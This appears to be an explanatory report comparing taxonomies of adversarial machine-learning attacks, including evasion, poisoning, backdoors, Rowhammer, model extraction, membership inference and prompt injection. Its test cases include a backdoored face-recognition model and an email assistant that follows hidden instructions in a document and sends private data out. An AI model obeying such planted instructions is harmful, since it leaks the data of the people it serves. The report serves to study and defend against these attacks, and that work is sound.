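# Taxonomies of adversarial machine learning threats and the relations between attacks that they miss

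## Attacks on machine learning and what a taxonomy of them should do

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. These systems include spam filters, malware detectors, face recognition and chatbots. By 2004 researchers had shown how to get messages past the simple statistical classifiers in spam filters, and in 2006 others used fake traffic to mislead a program that learned to recognise internet worms. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute inputs that fool neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute NIST's taxonomy, reports more than 11,354 papers on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

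The 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning are too many for one person to read, so people sort them. A taxonomy sorts attacks or defences into named classes by stated criteria. The field has many taxonomies, which use different criteria.

### How a model works and where an attacker can reach it

A machine-learning model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with code that uses them to turn an input into an output. A developer first collects examples, such as emails that people have marked as spam or text from the web. A training program runs the model on these examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The developer then saves the weights to a file and either keeps it on their own servers or uploads it to a public repository, where other people can download it and train the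 model further on their own data (fine-tuning). To deploy the model, an operator loads the file and connects the model to a program that passes it inputs from users, sensors or documents and acts on the outputs. Sending the model an input and receiving an output is called a query.

An attacker can interfere at nearly every point in this chain. Large training sets often consist of lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their pages. A supplier can tamper with the training code or the weights file. Once the model is running, an attacker may be able to corrupt the memory that holds it, craft its inputs, plant text in documents the system will fetch, or ask it questions and study the answers.

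These points also connect. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, assumes that operators periodically retrain a model on data from its own use. Where they do, someone who can only send inputs to the model can still affect its training data. In 2016, users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter, and Microsoft took it down less than 24 hours after launch.

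Ordinary break-ins mostly fall outside the subject, even when someone steals a model. If a thief logs in to a server with a stolen password and copies the weights file, Kiribuchi et al. and Vassilev et al. both leave that to conventional security.

### The main attacks

*Evasion* means altering an input at the time of use so that a trained model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. For instance, a few black and white stickers on a stop sign can make a car's vision system read it as a speed limit sign. An early form of the attack takes a picture x and a classifier f and looks for the smallest change δ such that f(x + δ) = t, where t is the wrong label the attacker wants. Attackers outside the laboratory may skip this calculation. In a study that Vassilev and colleagues describe, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector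 had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images.

*Poisoning* is tampering with training data, or with the model during training, to change what the model learns. For example, a spammer can send junk mail full of words from ordinary correspondence, so that a filter trained on it starts to mark legitimate email as spam.

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a door camera might recognise staff correctly but also admit any stranger wearing a certain pair of sunglasses. In 2017, Gu and colleagues built the first backdoor by poisoning. They added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels, and the classifier learned to associate the patch with the new label. Backdoors are usually made by poisoning, but a supplier can also write one into a model's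 weights or structure.

A *weight attack* changes a finished model's stored parameters. The best-known method is Rowhammer, in which a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. In the common 32-bit format, flipping only the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. By flipping a few bits, another program on the same machine might make a photo-sorting service mislabel everything without touching the service's training data or inputs.

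*Model extraction* means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. For example, a rival could send thousands of house descriptions to a paid valuation service and train its own model on the prices it gets back. The copy only has to give much the same answers as the original, and its weights can differ.

*Membership inference* is finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, an insurer who learns that a customer's record was in the training data also learns the diagnosis. Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so in a simple version of the attack, the attacker guesses "member" whenever the loss on a record is below the average for training records.

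*Prompt injection* is text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it in and indirect when it arrives inside material the model reads. A job applicant uses indirect injection, for example, by adding a line in white type to a CV that tells the screening software to rank that CV first. Language models are vulnerable because they receive instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text from a web form runs as a database command.

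### The main defences

In adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples during training and trains the model on them with their correct labels. Training against stronger attacks makes the model more resistant, but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Data filtering removes suspicious examples before training. An early method added examples one at a time and rejected any that lowered the model's accuracy. Filters like this work better when the attacker controls a large share of the data than when the poisoned examples are few and well hidden.

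Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the result. A training procedure M satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is near zero, an attacker who sees the result can hardly tell whether a given person's record was in the data, which directly limits membership inference. In practice people choose much larger values because small ones reduce accuracy. The 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61, which makes e^ε about 330 million. A bound that loose guarantees little by itself, so auditors estimate the real protection by attacking the system and measuring what leaks.

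Input and output checks scan for adversarial images, planted instructions or private data. Access limits restrict what an attacker can do or see by capping queries, withholding confidence scores or controlling who may fine-tune the model.

None of these defences is fully reliable. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences by designing attacks tailored to each. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined attacker with enough resources can get round query limits.

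### What the attacker damages and what the attacker knows

Computer security traditionally divides harm into three kinds. Confidentiality fails when someone learns what they should not, integrity fails when a system departs from its intended behaviour, and availability fails when legitimate users cannot get timely service. Membership inference and model extraction breach confidentiality, while evasion breaches integrity. Poisoning may breach integrity, or it may breach availability, for example by degrading a spam filter so badly that its owner switches it off. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" instead of "confidentiality" because "privacy" has come to cover both leaks about the model and the exposure of people in its training data in this field.

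One technique can cause several kinds of harm. Kiribuchi and colleagues distinguish eleven impacts on AI systems, including leaked training data, wasted computation and bypassed safeguards, and list prompt injection as a cause of six of them.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's structure and weights, and can calculate directly how a change to the input will change the output. With black-box access, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can typically only query it. Gray-box access covers everything in between. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but they let a defender test against the worst case.

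"Black-box" describes an attacker's initial access to a model, but an attacker who starts there can often approximate a white-box attack. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can make small changes to an input and use the changes in score to estimate the gradient, which white-box access would let them compute exactly. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model and attack it with white-box methods. The resulting attack often works on the real target too.

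### What a taxonomy is for, and four tests of one

The most basic use of a taxonomy is to provide a common vocabulary. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, justifies its specification *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) on the grounds that people share no common understanding of what counts as an attack on AI. Computer security had the same problem a generation earlier. In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, Howard and Longstaff (1998) complained that organisations could not combine or compare their records because each used its own terms.

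Reporting incidents depends on that vocabulary. CESNET, which operates the Czech academic network, writes in *Types of incidents and taxonomies in the wild mapped to mkII* that incident taxonomies are usually used to exchange reports and compile statistics, and that rigid ones become outdated as new kinds of incident appear. A taxonomy can also expose gaps. When Kiribuchi and colleagues compared their list with MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, they found that ATLAS had no entry for Rowhammer. A taxonomy can guide the choice of defence too. A team that knows its assistant failed through indirect prompt injection will examine what the assistant reads and what it is allowed to do, rather than its training data.

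Howard and Longstaff adopted a definition on which a taxonomy both partitions a body of knowledge and defines the relationship of the pieces. They wanted its categories to be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. For attacks on machine learning, four tests capture most of this:

- *Coverage*: every attack has a place.
- *Exclusivity*: each attack has only one place.
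- *Agreement*: two people working separately file the same attack alike.
- *Relations*: the scheme shows how its entries bear on one another, for example that one attack enables another, that two share a mechanism, or that a defence against one has a side effect on another.

Agreement combines "unambiguous" and "repeatable", and the relations test covers the second half of the definition. This report omits acceptance because it depends on the audience as much as on the scheme, and usefulness because it depends on the task.

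Not every taxonomy requires mutually exclusive classes. In Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, from a European network of incident-response teams, one incident may belong to several. Checking whether people using a taxonomy agree takes some work. In *An Analysis of the Computer and Network Attack Taxonomy*, Daigle (2001) gave respondents a questionnaire on two versions of Howard's scheme and judged both satisfactory. The questionnaire gathered opinions, whereas a direct test of agreement would give the same incidents to two people and count how often their classifications matched. Daigle's other finding may matter more in practice. The organisations that collected incident reports asked for some, but not all, of the information the taxonomy needed, and nobody can reliably classify an attack when a fact the category depends on is missing.

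Most taxonomies are trees, in which broad classes divide into narrower ones. A careful author can make a tree that passes the tests of coverage, exclusivity and agreement but still fails on relations. Each branch records that one thing is a kind of another, so a tree can express only how similar two attacks are, by how far up they share a parent. Similarity is the same in both directions, but a relation such as "extraction makes evasion easier" has a direction and may join two distant branches. Eleven attack types give 110 ordered pairs in which one type might help another, and a tree cannot record any of these relations.

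Howard and Longstaff accepted that a well-made list could be exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous and repeatable, but they thought its use was limited, partly because it had no structure to show how the categories related. Kiribuchi and colleagues show such relationships by drawing dashed arrows on their diagram from the results of one attack to other attacks those results could assist. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology* (2022) extends a taxonomy into an ontology, a model that also names the relationships between threats, the agents behind them and the assets at risk.

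The tests can also conflict. Real attacks tend to use several methods. A taxonomy that classifies the whole attack once hides its parts, while one that classifies each part puts a single attack in several categories. Howard and Longstaff dealt with this by treating an attack and an incident as different units. They also expected any taxonomy to fall short on some of their criteria, because it only approximates reality.

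### Three test cases

A company downloads a free image model from a public repository and uses it to check faces at a door. The model has a backdoor but performs normally in every test, because none of the test pictures contains the trigger. Months later, a visitor wears the trigger and the door opens. Fine-tuning the model on the company's own photographs might not have removed the backdoor, since researchers have built backdoors that survive fine-tuning. Anyone classifying this attack has to choose whether to file it under the tampering, the download or the visitor's picture, which may involve different people and happen far apart in time.

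*The poisoned document.* An employee asks an AI assistant with access to company email to summarise a document. The document contains hidden instructions to find private data and send it to an outside address, and the assistant follows them. This is indirect prompt injection, not poisoning in the sense defined above, because the attacker has not touched the training data. The attacker breaches integrity by redirecting the assistant in order to breach confidentiality.

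*The copied detector.* An attacker can submit files to a malware detector and read its verdicts but knows nothing else about it. The attacker collects enough verdicts to train a copy, then uses white-box methods on the copy to find a malicious file that the original misses. This is a model extraction carried out to enable an evasion. Vassilev and colleagues observe that extraction is often a step toward other attacks of this kind. They also record a similar real case, in which researchers trained a copy of Proofpoint's email protection system and used what they learned from it to get past the original.

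## Classification by the attacker's goal, knowledge and influence

One of the oldest ways to sort attacks on machine learning is by the properties of the attacker. Barreno, Nelson, Sears and colleagues proposed such a scheme in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). Barreno, Nelson and colleagues extended it in *The security of machine learning* (2010), and Huang, Joseph and colleagues revised it in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), which has the same title as the NIST taxonomy. *A Marauder’s Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) describes this as the classic way to present the field.

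### Three axes and eight classes

Barreno and colleagues have in mind a classifier that separates harmful inputs from benign ones, such as a spam filter or an intrusion detector. A false negative lets something harmful through, and a false positive blocks something benign. They place each attack on three axes:

- *Influence*: a causative attack uses control over training data to influence what the system learns. An exploratory attack exploits misclassifications but leaves training alone.
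- *Security violation*: an integrity attack compromises assets through false negatives. An availability attack denies service, usually through false positives.
- *Specificity*: a targeted attack focuses on a particular input. An indiscriminate attack covers a wide class of inputs.

The axes are independent, so they give eight classes. Each has an example involving a spam filter:

| | Integrity | Availability |
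|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Train the filter to pass one planned spam | Train the filter to block one particular email |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Train the filter to pass any of several spams | Train the filter to block normal email in general |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam | Flood one person's inbox with replies |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise any spam that will get through | Flood any of several inboxes with replies |

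The causative attacks work because the filter retrains on the mail it receives. Suppose a spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends an innocent message with the same words, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words are present treats the two messages as identical, so after learning to accept the innocent message, it may accept the pitch too.

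The flooded inbox is an odder example. The spammer puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a large spam run, and the victim receives thousands of bounce notices, holiday replies and complaints. None of these messages is spam, so the filter makes no mistake by letting them through. Barreno and colleagues acknowledged that exploratory availability attacks on the learning component itself were uncommon, but suggested that an attacker could send many emails with images, which some filters take much longer to analyse than text. Researchers have since built attacks of this sort on neural networks, called sponge attacks, using inputs that take unusually large amounts of time or energy to process. In slides for ETSI, Battista Biggio puts them in the same cell. The grid had a place for these attacks years before they had that name, which counts in favour of its coverage.

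### The game behind the axes

Barreno and colleagues also describe each attack as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H. The attacker chooses a procedure A_E for producing the inputs that the trained classifier will face and, if the attack is causative, a procedure A_T for influencing the training data. H then learns a classifier from the training data, and each side gains or loses according to the classifier's errors on the inputs from A_E. Influence determines which procedures the attacker can choose, and the other two axes determine how much each error counts. In an integrity attack, the defender's losses come mainly from false negatives, and in a targeted attack, only a few inputs matter.

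A causative attacker can thus act twice, before and after training. Huang and colleagues describe an example against a detector that learns the normal pattern of traffic on a network. The attacker adds traffic along one route and increases it every week, so that the detector learns to treat large volumes there as normal. Then the attacker sends a denial-of-service attack along the same route. When the added traffic grew by 5% or 15% a week, the detector missed many more attacks within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took much longer to have this effect but was harder to notice. Huang and colleagues classify this as an integrity attack because the detector produces false negatives, although it would be an availability attack if classified by the harm to the network.

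Their other experiments show that the specificity axis is gradual. They attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate email. Their dictionary attack poisons the filter with junk mail full of ordinary words, as in the earlier spam example, but uses a huge list to raise as many words' spam scores as possible. In the focused attack, the attacker tries to block one expected email, such as a customer's order to a competitor, by sending only words that it is likely to contain. Huang and colleagues ran 200 focused attacks on a filter trained on 5,000 emails, letting the attacker guess each word of the target correctly half the time. Both kinds of attack were highly effective when the attacker controlled only a small percentage of the training set. They differ only in the list of words, so an attack using a list of common business terms would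 fall somewhere between targeted and indiscriminate.

Huang and colleagues also added privacy violations to the violation axis, bringing the number of classes to twelve. In these attacks, the attacker uses the classifier's responses to learn confidential information. They also redefined availability attacks as those that cause so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes effectively unusable. Under this definition, an attack that makes a spam filter guess at random is clearly an availability attack. Under the 2010 definitions, one could argue that it violates either integrity or availability, since the filter also lets spam through.

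### Adding knowledge and writing the attack as a formula

Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm and often knows something about the training data. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) lets this knowledge vary and describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Capability combines influence with limits on how the attacker can alter the data. For instance, malware must still work after the attacker has changed it.

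Their account of the goal adds error specificity, which is whether the attacker needs a particular wrong answer or will accept any wrong answer. The distinction matters only when a system has more than two classes, since a spam filter can only misclassify spam as legitimate email. An intruder trying to open a door may need a face recogniser to mistake them for a particular employee, while a fugitive walking past a camera only needs it to get their identity wrong. Some authors call an attack "targeted" if it needs a particular wrong answer, as the intruder's does. Barreno and colleagues use the same word for an attack on a particular input, so an attack may count as targeted under one definition but not the other.

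Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as

θ = (D, X, f, w),

where D is the training data, X is the set of features the model uses, f is the learning algorithm and w is the trained weights. A hat marks something the attacker has to estimate. With white-box access, the attacker knows all four. In a typical gray-box case, θ = (D̂, X, f, ŵ): the attacker knows the features and the kind of model, collects similar data and trains a surrogate to estimate the weights. With black-box access, all four have hats. Biggio and Roli call this "zero-knowledge" but point out that the attacker still knows what task the system performs and must have some idea of what it examines. If a malware detector runs each file and watches what it does, an attacker who adds code that never runs will achieve nothing.

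The general attack is then an optimisation problem:

D_c* ∈ arg max over D_c′ ∈ Φ(D_c) of A(D_c′, θ).

D_c is the set of samples the attacker starts with, and D_c′ is an altered version of it. Φ(D_c) contains every altered version the attacker can make, so it represents the attacker's capability. A scores how well the altered samples serve the attacker's goal, given the attacker's knowledge θ. D_c* is the version in Φ(D_c) with the highest score.

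For evasion, D_c is a single input x at the time of use, and the trained weights stay fixed. If the attacker will accept any wrong answer, the problem becomes:

maximise f_wrong(x′) − f_right(x′) over x′, subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max.

f_right is the model's score for the correct class, f_wrong is its highest score for any other class, and d measures how far the altered input x′ is from the original. The model gets x′ wrong when f_wrong is greater than f_right. The version in the previous section minimizes the change needed to produce a chosen wrong label, whereas this one maximizes f_wrong − f_right while keeping d within a fixed limit.

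For poisoning, D_c is a set of training samples, and the attacker's choice affects the weights:

maximise L(D_val, w*) over D_c′ ∈ Φ(D_c), where w* = arg min over w of 𝓛(D_tr ∪ D_c′, w).

D_tr is the clean training data and 𝓛 is the quantity that training minimises, usually the loss plus a penalty for complexity. Training on the clean and poisoned data together gives the weights w*. L(D_val, w*) is the loss those weights produce on D_val, a set of samples that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. The attack is indiscriminate if D_val is a broad sample of normal email, and targeted if it contains one email.

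The poisoning problem is much harder to solve because one optimisation sits inside another. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), give examples of both. For evasion, Goodfellow and colleagues found a shortcut that needs only one gradient calculation:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(w, x, y)).

J is the cost used in training, y is the correct label and ε is the most that any pixel may change. The method changes each pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the cost. A model with close to the best accuracy of its time on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images this method produced. Some poisoning attacks, by contrast, have to train a new model to evaluate each candidate sample.

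How much data an attack needs also depends on what the attacker may alter. In one experiment that Papernot and colleagues describe, an attacker who could only change labels degraded a two-class model by flipping about 40% of them at random. Starting with the labels of points that the model classified confidently reduced this to 30%. An attacker who can change the data in any way can need far less. Kearns and Li proved that no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of at most ε if such an attacker controls ε/(1 + ε) or more of the training data, which is about 9% for an error rate of 10%. The figures are not directly comparable, because Kearns and Li give a worst case over all problems, while the label-flipping results come from particular datasets.

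### Following data through the system

Papernot and colleagues consider the whole system around the model, following data from the physical world through a sensor and preprocessing to the model, and from there to an action. An attacker may be able to set the exact numbers that enter the model, or may control only the object in front of the camera. In the second case, the attacker needs a change that survives the camera and the preprocessing. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed the printouts, and an object recogniser still misclassified them.

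Papernot and colleagues also rank training-phase attackers by strength. The weakest can only read some of the training data, which may be enough to train a substitute model. Stronger attackers insert samples or modify existing ones. The strongest change the learning algorithm itself, which Papernot and colleagues call logic corruption. The 2010 definition of a causative attack requires control over training data, so it leaves out an attacker who alters only the training code.

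They group the attacker's goals into two pairs. Integrity and availability attacks both aim at the model's outputs and often use the same methods, while confidentiality and privacy attacks both extract information about the model or its data. They also give poisoning and evasion a common explanation. Guarantees about a model's accuracy assume that it will face data from the same distribution it learned from. Poisoning changes the distribution during training, and evasion changes it during use. Barreno and colleagues had made the same point about this assumption, but their grid shows neither the pairs nor the common explanation.

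### What multiplying axes does to the number of classes

Each additional axis multiplies the number of possible classes. Biggio and Roli distinguish three violations, two kinds of attack specificity, two kinds of error specificity, three levels of knowledge and two kinds of influence, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 classes. Many of these make little sense. For example, membership inference is not meant to cause an error, so error specificity does not apply.

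*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) treats many such combinations as separate attacks. Its tables list 78 attacks, of which 40 target integrity, 25 availability and 13 privacy. Fourteen of the 78 are forms of targeted data poisoning. Twelve of those 14 combine three levels of model access (white-box, confidence scores or decisions only), two kinds of data (the real training data or surrogate data) and two times when the attacker can get feedback from the model (during training or only once it is in service). In the other two, the attacker gets no feedback and relies on a substitute model built with either real or surrogate data.

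Splitting attacks this finely helps to estimate risk, as in FRAME, a tool that ranks the threats to a particular system. The system's owner answers a questionnaire about what a chosen attacker could do, such as changing labels or seeing confidence scores, and the tool gives each ability a score from 0 to 1. It estimates an attack's feasibility by multiplying the scores for all the abilities the attack requires. It then combines the result with success rates from published research and the harm the attack would do. If the system returns only decisions, attacks that need confidence scores become infeasible while those that need only decisions remain possible, a difference that a single entry for "poisoning" or "evasion" would hide.

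The number of entries for a type of attack is a poor guide to how serious it is. By the definitions used here, 56 of the 78 entries are forms of poisoning and only five are evasion, because poisoning has more settings to vary. Yet when Shapira and colleagues applied FRAME to six real systems, evasion by an attacker who sees only the model's decisions ranked among the top threats in nearly every one.

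Three specialists rated the accuracy of the rankings 9 out of 10 on average. They discussed each system as a group after seeing FRAME's output, so their scores, like the answers to Daigle's questionnaire, are opinions rather than a test of agreement.

FRAME also scores each attack separately. For a model that scores product reviews on a shopping site, it gave the leading evasion attack 5.984 out of 10 and model extraction 2.682. According to its description of the extraction attack, an attacker could use the copied model to develop further attacks, but a successful extraction does not raise the evasion score. When Shapira and colleagues added adversarial training, they multiplied the evasion score by 0.3, which reduced it to 1.795. Extraction stayed at 2.682 because the tool changes only the scores of attacks that its table marks as mitigated by the defence, so the ranking would not show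 a side effect on any other attack.

### The three test cases on the axes

The table uses the three original axes, with privacy added, and Biggio and Roli's levels of knowledge.

| Test case | Influence | Violation | Specificity | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored download | Causative | Integrity | Disputed | White-box at upload, gray-box after fine-tuning |
| Poisoned document | Exploratory | Integrity and privacy | Depends on the intended victims | Black-box |
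| Copied detector: making the copy | Exploratory | Privacy | Indiscriminate | Black-box |
| Copied detector: evading the original | Exploratory | Integrity | Indiscriminate | Black-box for the original, white-box for the copy |

The classification can treat the tampering and the visitor's picture in the backdoored download as one attack, because a causative attacker can act both before and after training. It has no place for the company's decision to download the model, since the attacker doesn't make that decision. If the supplier wrote the backdoor straight into the weights, the 2010 definition does not strictly apply, because the supplier never touched the training data. Shapira and colleagues avoid this problem by including manipulation of the model itself in their definition of causative attacks.

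Specificity is harder to settle. Shapira and colleagues class backdoors as selective, their term for attacks on specific inputs or groups of inputs, and Biggio groups them with targeted poisoning. But this backdoor admits anyone who wears the trigger, and someone applying the 2010 wording could reasonably call that a wide class of inputs. The scheme does poorly on agreement here because people with the same facts can classify the backdoor differently.

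The poisoned document does not fit a definition of integrity attacks based on false negatives, because an assistant that summarises documents does not sort them into harmful and benign. Papernot and colleagues define an integrity attack as one that makes the model behave as the attacker chooses, which fits this case much better. The attack also breaches privacy, so it belongs in two columns. It is unclear from the description whether the attacker wrote the document for one company or left it where any assistant might read it.

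The copied-detector attack occupies two rows because its steps have different goals. The 2010 scheme has no privacy violation, so the attack would have occupied only one. Barreno and colleagues treat queries that reveal information about a classifier as part of A_E, the procedure an exploratory attacker uses to find inputs to send, so the copying would count as part of the evasion. Adding privacy makes the theft visible but splits the attack across two rows, and neither row records that the copy made the evasion possible.

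### Shared mechanisms and single acts

The axes can also separate attacks that work in almost the same way. Barreno and colleagues describe two attacks by Newsome and colleagues on Polygraph, a system that learns to recognise malware that changes its form. In both, the attacker adds irrelevant features to malicious samples that Polygraph uses for training. One part of Polygraph learns which features malware must have, so the attacker can later evade detection by leaving out the irrelevant ones. Another part learns which features make malware more likely, so it starts to block harmless traffic that contains them. Because the two parts learn differently, the first attack is an integrity violation and the second is an availability violation, and they go in different columns. A defender who wants to keep such samples out of the training set would have to look in both columns.

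Biggio and Roli's formula connects some of the attacks that the grid separates. It treats evasion and poisoning as versions of one problem, which shows why gradient-based methods work for both. It can also represent the effect of extraction, the first step in the copied-detector example. Before copying the detector, the attacker has a poor estimate ŵ of its weights, or none. Afterwards, the attacker has a surrogate that behaves much like the original. Extraction therefore improves θ, the attacker's knowledge, in the evasion problem. But the formula takes θ as given and does not include the queries that produced it.

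Barreno and colleagues could reply that the copied detector is an unfair test, because they set out to describe threat models rather than campaigns. They define a threat model as a profile of attackers' motivation and capabilities. Testers use this profile to decide what kind of attacker to simulate. They can test a malware detector against an attacker who has a good surrogate without knowing how the attacker got the surrogate. Biggio and Roli also want designers to simulate attacks before deploying a system. On this view, it is reasonable to split the copied detector into two threats for the tester to examine, because each may need a different defence.

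The reply answers the complaint about exclusivity well, because a threat model does not need to give a whole campaign one place, but it is weaker on relations between attacks. Barreno and colleagues advise defenders to limit what attackers can learn about a classifier because this makes harmful inputs harder to find, so their advice depends on a link between learning about a model and evading it. They also allow the game to repeat, with both players remembering earlier rounds, but each round has the same structure and the same kind of objective, whereas an attacker who steals a model in the first round and evades it in the second has changed goals. Someone deciding whether to cap queries to the malware detector needs to know how much harder the cap would make later evasion, and a list of separate threat models does not contain that information.

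## Surveys organised by application domain

Biggio and Roli's formula applies to any kind of data because it does not specify which changes an attacker can make. Someone testing a real system has to specify them, and the possible changes to a photograph differ from those to a program. Many surveys therefore keep to one domain, meaning the kind of data or application a model serves, such as images, speech or malware detection. A domain-specific survey typically explains how models in the domain work, sorts attacks by goal and knowledge, and adds some categories that suit the data.

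### What the surveys contain

Images have the largest literature. Akhtar and Mian published an early survey in 2018. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) covers only object recognition, because most publications concern it and its examples are easy to illustrate, and only attacks made while the model is in use. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal and knowledge, and by whether the attacker adds noise to an image or transforms it, for instance by rotating it. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) also covers attacks on training, and adds three axes for the altered image: scope (whether a change works on one image or on almost any), visibility (whether people can see the change), and measurement (the formula for its size). Two of the six visibility values do not describe attacks, because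 they cover changes too weak to fool the model and noise that nobody added maliciously.

More recent surveys divide the vision literature in other ways. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) has separate parts on changes to pixels, to physical objects and to a model's internal representation of an image. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) matches defences to the types of attack they work best against. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) covers only attacks that transfer from one model to another. It sorts more than a hundred of them into six classes by technique, such as transforming the input while computing the attack or attacking several substitute models at once.

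For text, the extra category is usually the size of the unit that the attacker changes. According to *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted attacks by knowledge, by goal and by whether the attacker changes characters, words or sentences. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) explains that an attacker may swap two letters, replace a word or rewrite the whole sentence.

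Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, review attacks on systems that recognise people by voice. Their search of five databases up to March 2026 returned 4,957 records, from which they kept 86 studies. They divide attacks into four families: data poisoning, adversarial perturbations, deepfakes, and adversarial spoofing, in which the attacker alters a fake voice so that it also gets past a fake-voice detector. None of the six earlier surveys they examined covers more than one family. They also classify attacks along axes that include delivery channel (whether the attacker sends a sound file or plays the sound to a microphone) and composition complexity, which runs from level 0, such as replaying a recording, to level 4, in which the attacker keeps adjusting the attack based on the system's outputs.

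Organising a survey by application helps it cover attacks such as deepfakes. A deepfake is a newly generated recording, so a survey of small changes to existing recordings could leave it out. Yet Kamel and colleagues find that recordings with small changes often fail when the attacker plays them aloud, whereas deepfakes succeed without access to the model.

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) proposes a seven-category taxonomy for malware and intrusion detection. Corona and colleagues had earlier separated evasion from poisoning in a taxonomy that *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes as one of the first for intrusion detection.

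A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as accounts joined by friendships. A graph neural network classifies each node partly by its neighbours, so an attacker can influence a node's classification by changing an account's details, adding or removing friendships, or creating fake accounts. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a shift in research towards attacks that add fake nodes, because changing existing friendships is often impractical. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a general survey with a section on attacks, includes defences specific to graphs, such as giving less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, where attacks concentrate.

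In *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey of Attacks, Defenses, and Standards*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) mention two ways to attack reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. An attacker can feed the model false observations or tamper with its rewards. For large language models, they list prompt injection, poisoning of the initial training data, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. They observe that these attacks typically depend on content, tools and interaction rather than on small numerical changes.

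Agents that act in the physical world combine several domains. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) covers attacks on a robot's hearing and sorts them by the attacker's knowledge and by whether the attacker alters a digital recording or the sound in the room. Kamel and colleagues describe a similar overlap in voice systems that pass sound to a language model. They note that an attacker could hide spoken instructions in the audio, and they acknowledge that this threat does not fit neatly into the older taxonomy.

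### What an attacker may change

The usual limit on a change to an image is a norm. If an attacker changes n pixel values by δ₁, …, δₙ, the size of the whole change is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. With p = ∞, it is the largest change to any one value. By convention, p = 0 means the number of values changed. If an attacker changes 100 values by 2 each, the change measures 100 for p = 0, 20 for p = 2 and 2 for p = ∞. Changing a single value by 20 gives 1, 20 and 20. The two changes are the same size for p = 2, although people might notice only the second, as a dot. Machado and colleagues explain that researchers rely on norms because it is difficult to define a measure of what human vision can detect.

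An attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount. Models represent each word as a list of numbers, and a gradient can show how to change those numbers, but the result usually doesn't match any word. In one attack that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, the attacker instead chooses the dictionary word closest to the direction the gradient indicates. The new word also has to preserve the meaning. In a film review, replacing "good" with "fine" might be acceptable, but replacing it with "bad" changes the correct answer. Readers can also see the replacement, as *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) points out, whereas they often cannot see a change to a few pixels.

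With sound, the limit depends on how the attack arrives. Someone who uploads a file controls every number in it. Someone who plays the file through a loudspeaker does not, because *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a system that records the sound from the room and digitises it again. Echoes, background noise and the microphone can all spoil the attack. Kamel and colleagues report that attackers prepare for this by simulating rooms. In the notation of the previous section, the attacker chooses δ to maximise the average of

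f_wrong(r(x + δ)) − f_right(r(x + δ))

over many simulated rooms r, where r(x + δ) is the altered sound as a microphone in that room would record it.

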